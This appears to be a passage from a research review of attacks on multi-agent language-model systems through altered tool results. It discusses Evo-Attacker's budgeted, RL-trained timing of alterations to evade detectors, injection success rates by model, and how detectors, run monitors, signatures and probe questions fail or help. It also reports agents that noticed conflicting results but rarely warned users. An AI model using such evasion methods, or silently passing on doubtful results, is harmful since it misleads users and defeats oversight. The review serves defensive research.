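| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More turns helped the attacker against most models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns, because the longer attack adapts as it goes while the single message follows a fixed template. The newest models in the table were about a year old by late 2026, and one of them resisted both attacks completely.

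Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences against single injections don't work well against long attacks. This holds for some types of attack, such as planting false memories, where the detector lowered the success rate against Gemini only from 67% to 55%. But the detector worked well against task injection for most models. A detector has several chances to stop an attack that depends on several altered results. If an attack needed all five turns and one detection stopped it, catching just 31% of the injected texts would explain the drop with GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues did not report how often the detector flagged harmless text, or how well it worked against the single message.

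### More wrong messages or worse ones

Huang and colleagues' experiment on code-writing teams comes closest to separating the number of changes from their severity. They varied both the share of the faulty agent's messages that contained errors and the share of lines they corrupted in each of those messages. The table shows the average percentage of problems the six teams solved, which was 64.7% without errors.

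| Lines corrupted in each faulty message | 20% of messages faulty | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.6 | 52.9 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
| 40% | 53.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 29.9 |
| 60% | 53.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 22.7 |

(The paper prints 48.44 where the table has 39.1, but the six teams' scores average 39.1.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. The averages only partly support this. Starting from errors in 20% of messages and 20% of lines, doubling either percentage does the same harm, and a difference appears only when one or the other is tripled. When every message is faulty, more errors per message do a lot of additional damage.

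The results for individual teams give clearer support than the averages. In five of the six teams, doubling the number of faulty messages did more harm than doubling the errors in each faulty message. In the sixth, the opposite effect was large enough to make the averages equal.

Severe errors may lose some of their effect because they attract attention. With 20% of messages faulty, three teams did slightly better when 60% of the lines were wrong than when 40% were. Huang and colleagues think other agents noticed the badly damaged messages and asked for corrections. The improvements were four to seven problems out of 164, so they could be due to chance. The teams ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and no separate detector checked the messages. An attacker facing a detector might not benefit from spreading errors over more messages.

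Which agents the attacker corrupts can matter as much as how many. In a team solving maths problems, corrupting the agent that wrote solutions lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. Corrupting both the writer and the agent that reviewed solutions lowered it to 14%, and corrupting the writer and the planner lowered it to 12%. With a different method of corruption, accuracy was 14% for the writer and reviewer and 2% for the writer and planner.

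More recent models also accept subtle errors more often than glaring ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, by putting false answers into their search results. On average, the models repeated a plausible false answer 68.0% of the time, an invented name or absurd number 36.9%, and an answer to an unrelated question 12.6%. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, accepted plausible false answers about half the time.

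Agents often made extra tool calls when results were false, which suggests that they sometimes noticed a problem. An attacker with no limit on changes can falsify the results of those extra calls too. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) allows for this by counting an agent as recovered only if its final answer is correct. The number of changes may therefore matter most when the agent is careful, because the attacker needs later changes to hide the first.

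There is little evidence on whether early or late changes do more harm. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), false tool results lowered the accuracy of two Claude models on maths problems from 100% to 72.4% and 81.5%. But in 213 of the 221 runs with a false result, it came on the first tool call. The agent answered correctly in all of the other eight runs, which came from only two problems.

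## A limit of three altered tool results in language-model agents (2026)

Evo-Attacker can alter at most three tool results in a run, a limit Yan and colleagues set to avoid triggering detection systems. MAST, built by several of the same researchers, alters messages and can change any number of them as long as each one looks harmless.

### Attack, search again or wait

Evo-Attacker controls the tools of one agent in a team. A real attacker might get this control by intercepting network traffic or taking over an outside service. Evo-Attacker sees each request the agent sends to a tool and each result the tool returns, and can replace a result before the agent reads it. It also knows the task, the structure of the team and the agent's role. It can't read the messages between agents or look inside their models.

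The attacker is a language model with a memory of earlier attacks. At each turn, it searches this memory for similar situations. If it finds enough guidance and the current tool results include a good target, it alters one result. If it needs more guidance, it searches again with a better query. If the results matter little to the task, or their format is so strict that a change would probably fail an automatic check, it leaves them alone and saves its budget.

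In theory, the value of waiting depends on how many interventions are left. Evo-Attacker's software checks that some budget remains before it makes a change, but the published formula for the attacker's decision doesn't include how much remains. The attacker can at best infer this from the history of the run.

### Training on the outcome of a run

The memory starts empty. An untrained attacker fills it by practising on 500 shopping tasks and 50 programming problems. Whenever the team fails a task, the attacker stores the whole run, including its own changes. Later it looks up the five entries most similar to its current situation.

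But teams also fail without an attack. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a chain of agents failed 34% of the problems with no attacker and 67% with the trained attacker. Unless the attack sometimes made a failing team succeed, about half of the failures under attack would have happened anyway. The untrained attacker did less damage, so an even larger share of the "successes" in its memory were probably failures that would have happened without it.

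After this practice phase, Yan and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a run is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{the team fails}]+0.5\,R_{\text{struct}},$$

where the first term is 1 if the team fails and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{struct}}$ penalises badly formatted output and attempts to exceed the budget. The attacker tries each task eight times. All its decisions in attempt $i$ then get the same credit,

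$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{average of the eight rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the eight rewards}}.$$

Suppose the team fails in three of the eight attempts and the attacker gets no penalties. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so every decision in those three attempts gets a credit of 1.29 and every decision in the other five gets −0.77. If the attacker altered three results in one attempt and only one of them mattered, training credits all three equally. The attacker can learn which kind of change matters only by comparing many attempts. When a team fails all eight times, the rewards don't differ and the attacker learns nothing, so training handles tasks the team would have failed anyway better than the memory does.

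Evo-Attacker's reward does not measure detection or penalize interventions within the budget, so the attacker has no incentive to stop after one or two changes if a third might help. The game-playing attacker of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, incurs a fixed penalty for each intervention.

### From 75 solved problems to 38

Yan and colleagues tested three kinds of team. In flat teams, three agents discuss the task as equals and a separate model puts together the answer. In chains, three agents work one after another. Hierarchies have three levels, with two agents under each parent. The victims ran on Qwen3-14B and the attacker on the smaller Qwen3-8B, both open models from 2025.

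For comparison, the researchers ran four earlier attacks. Forced Output tampers with tool results to make an agent produce a particular text or command. InjecAgent hides instructions in the results, Prompt Infection hides instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and Web Fraud replaces links. The table shows the teams' scores with no attack, under whichever earlier attack did the most damage, and under Evo-Attacker with a budget of three. The tasks use different scoring methods, so scores are comparable only within a row.

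| Task | Chain: no attack | Best earlier attack | Evo-Attacker | Hierarchy: no attack | Best earlier attack | Evo-Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.8 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiAgentBench (programming) | 63.4 | 47.9 | 37.8 | 69.6 | 58.3 | 49.7 |
| MultiAgentBench (research) | 81.2 | 63.1 | 53.1 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench (research) | 32.2 | 25.4 | 21.1 | 38.5 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
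| WebArena (websites) | 30.8 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 35.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 62.8 | 45.7 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 52.6 | 40.9 |

The attacker practised on 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems, which left 114. Going by its scores, the chain solved 75 of those without an attack and 38 under attack. The attacker's memory contained only shopping and programming runs, so the damage to research tasks shows that the method also works on other kinds of tasks.

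Evo-Attacker reduced the chains' scores by an average of 44% and the hierarchies' by 35%. Yan and colleagues say that hierarchies filter out obvious changes as information passes between levels. The number of agents may also matter, because the attacker controls only one agent's tools, and a chain has three agents while a hierarchy built as they describe has seven.

Teams built on better models lost less of their score. On the MultiAgentBench programming tasks, teams using GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 27 to 29%, compared with 40% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for the small model Ministral-3-8B. None of these models is nearly as capable as the best models of late 2026.

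### Whether three is a tight limit

Yan and colleagues don't report a budget for the four earlier attacks. Part of Evo-Attacker's lead may come from being allowed to alter three results if the earlier attacks altered only one per run, but its lead is more impressive if they altered every result and it altered at most three. The earlier attacks also rely on fixed methods, and Web Fraud can do little in a programming task, where there are few links to replace.

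The paper doesn't give the number of tool calls per run either, though it says that WebArena tasks often take ten or more steps. The number varies widely between tests like this. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) used tasks whose reference solutions take a median of seven calls. *ProbeID* (2026), which presents a method for verifying a tool's identity, reports 1,476 checkable calls in 16 tasks, or about 92 per task. Three alterations would affect 43% of the calls in a seven-call task but only about 3% in a 92-call task. In a short programming task, a budget of three might let Evo-Attacker alter every result its target receives.

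Yan and colleagues varied the budget from one to five altered results on the shopping task and one of the research tasks. The damage grew with the budget, especially on the research task, where other agents often corrected a single false result. So the attacker could do more damage with more than three changes.

This test measures only the benefit of extra changes. In the toy trade-off between success and detection, the best number of changes depended on how often the detector caught each one. Without that detection rate, the results don't show whether an attacker who wants to stay hidden should stop at one, three or five changes. The paper also doesn't report how many changes the attacker made under each limit. Fan and colleagues' attacker, which crashed simulated cars, used far fewer on average than its limit allowed.

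### How much choosing the moment adds

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows how many points the teams lost, averaged over all three structures. The last row averages the results of the best earlier attack in each category.

| Version of the attack | Programming | Research | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.5 | 18.6 | 22.3 |
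| Without judging whether to attack | 17.5 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| Without memory | 14.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| Without training | 12.2 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Best earlier attack | 17.2 | 8.9 | 13.8 |

Evo-Attacker did about a third less damage without the step that judges whether to attack. Yan and colleagues say it then used its budget on unimportant results. Removing the memory or the training weakened the attack more, which suggests that choosing what to write in an altered result mattered at least as much as choosing when to alter one.

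Even the loss of a third isn't purely an effect of timing, because the judging step also checks whether an old attack suits the current situation and lets the attacker search its memory again. A cleaner test would choose the three results at random but let the attacker write its changes as usual. The paper doesn't include that comparison, which was also missing from the first work on timed attacks against game-playing agents.

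How much training matters may depend on the attacker's model. An untrained attacker based on GPT-4o-mini lowered the teams' scores by 23.5 points on web tasks, slightly more than the trained Qwen3-8B attacker did. On research tasks it lowered them by 14.4 points, about twice as much as the untrained Qwen3-8B attacker.

### Stealth judged one result at a time

Yan and colleagues gave altered tool results to five detectors based on language models. Each detector saw the agent's request and the returned result, and checked whether the result fitted the request, whether it contained malicious instructions and whether its format was normal. The researchers report that a consistently high share of altered results got past the detectors on all the tasks, with higher shares on research and web tasks, where a lot of ordinary text can hide a change.

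The test measures whether an alteration looks strange. A false but plausible search result would pass all three checks because the detectors had no independent way to verify it. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often the detectors flagged unaltered results, so we don't know how well they could distinguish these from altered ones.

Yan and colleagues also give no detection rates for different budgets. Each detector checks one result at a time, so extra alterations would only give it more chances to catch one. Their experiments therefore don't test their reason for the limit of three, which is that it helps the attacker avoid detection.

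### Whether a few steps decide a run

A small budget makes sense for the attacker only if a few steps matter much more than the rest. Several 2026 papers look for such steps in the runs of language-model agents, usually to improve the agents.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried replacing one step at a time in 1,299 failed runs. Changing a single step turned failure into success in 42.7% of the runs, and in most of these only one or two steps had this effect. For programming tasks, the researchers checked the result by carrying out the rest of the run, and the figure was 41.2%. For the other tasks, they mostly relied on a model's prediction of the outcome, which is weaker evidence.

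Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, did a similar search with a small research agent. A stronger model suggested a different action at a promising step, and the original agent continued from there. The researchers kept only the suggestions that led to a correct answer. Training the agent on these steps, about 16% of all steps, raised its accuracy on one benchmark by a relative 37% and worked better than training on every step.

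Both papers start with failed runs, but an attacker needs a step where one false result would ruin a successful run. The steps where one correction rescues a failing run aren't necessarily the same ones.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) is a closer test for tool results because it changed what the agent read. The researchers deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results and replayed the rest of the run, for 23,322 documents in all. The median document made no difference to the answer, the quality of the next search or the number of searches. Deleting a document lowered the agent's combined score in about 37% of cases. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, because deleting a document slightly improved the final answer on average.

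How useful a document looked by itself was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the run (correlation −0.026). In one case, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, which didn't answer the question, but without that passage the agent never learned whose party to look up. An attacker who skips results that seem irrelevant to the task, as Evo-Attacker can, might miss this kind of result. The agent in this test used a small 2024 model and could search at most four times, so longer runs may behave differently.

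In an experiment, Kraishan changed a single tool result in each run to something plausible but wrong, without trying to pick a critical moment. Afterwards, the agent's files, orders or bookings matched those from a clean run 60.4% of the time. Two clean runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time, so the false value had almost no measurable effect. This measure leaves out false information that the agent only passes on to the user, so the real harm may be greater.

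### Early results and late ones

A few experiments vary when in a run the agent meets the altered result.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) hid a malicious instruction in one tool result per run. GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 of 20 runs when it was in the first result, 4 of 20 in the second, 2 of 20 in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. The tasks normally took about three calls, so the zeros for the fourth and fifth results may partly reflect runs that ended before the instruction appeared. *ToolHazard* (2026) also found that injected instructions worked better the earlier the agent encountered them.

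False facts may affect agents differently than instructions do. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received true, irrelevant, misleading or no search results. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with true results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when every result was misleading. It scored 39.1 when it received misleading results early but could get true ones later, so it recovered most of the loss.

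In a separate test that scored each run as a success or failure, a misleading result from the first search alone caused a large share of the total drop in this model's score. GPT-4o's score fell little when only the first result was misleading, but it fell from 65.8 to 2.8 when all the results were. So an attacker with a small budget may have to do more than alter the first search result when targeting a better model.

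Ordinary mistakes also tend to come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people, helped by a language model, label the steps of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In the median run, the mistake that decided the outcome came at step 7 of 27. By about step 12, half the runs were beyond recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was a false assumption about the task or the computer the agent was working on. An altered tool result could lead an agent to make the same kind of assumption.

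Finding the decisive step is difficult even with the full log. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the best methods that only read the log picked the right step about 14% of the time on a standard test. *FALAT* (2026) raised this to 46.0% for automatically generated runs and 29.1% for a smaller, hand-crafted set. An attacker has to judge a step before knowing what comes next, which is even harder unless they can practise on similar runs.

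### Monitoring a run while it happens

A defender could watch how the whole run develops. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the first part of a run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. When given only the task's name, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point. When also given the task's requirements, it caught 28.8%. Its flags were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 8.7% of the failures before they became irreversible.

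The monitor raised a false alarm on 2 to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. A monitor that checked after every step with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in about half of all 27-step runs if its errors were independent. Errors within one run are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

These runs contained ordinary mistakes, and a monitor trained on attacks might do better. Still, an attacker who makes three subtle changes early in a run could easily finish before a monitor like this one detects anything.

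*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a second language model that checks an agent's claims against its tool results and prompts it to correct mistakes. This reduced the number of invented answers when tools broke down. If an attacker has altered the tool results, the same check could do harm, because it would compare the agent's claims with false evidence and might push an uncertain agent back towards the false result.

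### Asking the agent to be careful

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to check what its tools return. When Kraishan added this instruction, agents noticed plausible false values no more often than without it. Across runs with and without the instruction, agents treated a false value as a problem in 58.8% of runs, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded normally.

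Yang and colleagues had slightly more success by asking agents to look into conflicting results with further tool calls. On average across six models, the share of false search answers that agents repeated fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the share of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Labelling search results as unreliable reduced the share for search answers to 70.3%.

The agents often seemed to detect a problem but rarely warned the user. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96% of the cases where they repeated a false calculation. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning. More capable models share part of the problem, as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and two others gave up 33 to 40% of their correct answers when search results contradicted those answers.

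These tests didn't limit the number of false results. Against an attacker with a budget of three, extra checks should help more, because the attacker must use another intervention on each check or let a true result through. Qwen2.5-7B recovered once it received true results, which suggests that this could work if the agent makes the extra checks.

### Signed tool results

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test digital signatures on tool results. With a signature, the tool's provider uses a secret key to compute a code from the result, and the agent's software checks that the code matches. If someone changes even one digit on the way, the check fails. An attacker who only intercepts network traffic would then have no usable interventions, however many the budget allowed.

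The code also has to show that a result is recent, or an attacker could save a genuine share price and send it again a week later. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes adding a time stamp and a one-time number to each message between agents and tools, so that the software can reject copies and messages more than 30 seconds old. To ease the transition, the software would at first accept unsigned services with a warning, which would leave those services open to tampering.

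Signatures already work on other channels that agents use. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) uses them between an agent and its language model's provider, where they expose any change to a signed part of the model's output. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two of four large vendors sign the tool calls their models make. These signatures prove what the model asked for, but not that the tool's result is genuine.

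*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signed handoffs between agents and found that signing stopped tampering in transit. All the remaining unsafe actions came from content that was wrong before it was signed. If Evo-Attacker took over the search service itself, it could sign its false results with the service's key.

*ChronosAttack* (2026) tested an attacker who could delay tool results but not alter them. In tasks where the agent had to choose between options after reading three results, certain delays made GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more likely to choose the attacker's option. Gemini 3.6 Flash became much less likely to choose it, and DeepSeek V4 Flash hardly changed. A defender could probably prevent this by waiting for all the results and presenting them in a fixed order.

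### Test questions and strict rules

A defender can ask a service questions with known answers to check whether the service itself has turned malicious. *ProbeID* tested this check on tools that an impostor had replaced. Without the check, the impostors returned false values in 93 of 1,476 calls, and these reached 15 of the 16 tasks. Even a small share of false results will reach nearly every task if the tasks are long enough. With the check, 20 of 1,159 calls returned false values, in 9 tasks, and the system refused another 102 calls. It refused no calls when the tools were genuine.

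The test questions have to stay secret, or the impostor can answer only those correctly. If an impostor gives true answers to 97% of possible questions, 100 secret questions chosen at random would expose it about 95% of the time. But this assumes that whether it answers truthfully depends only on the question. Evo-Attacker also uses what has happened so far in the run, so it could answer every test question truthfully and wait for a better moment to give a false answer. Comparing results from independent services during the run would be a stronger check, though it requires extra calls.

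Allow-lists, the other defence that Yan and colleagues left untested, restrict the arguments an agent can pass to its tools. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers can't send money to a stranger, whatever a false tool result contains. But strict rules can also interfere with normal work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tracks where data came from and blocks unauthorised actions. The system blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and one way of rewriting the data still got past it. Such rules also offer little protection for research tasks, where the harm may be a false figure in a report that the agent was authorised to write.
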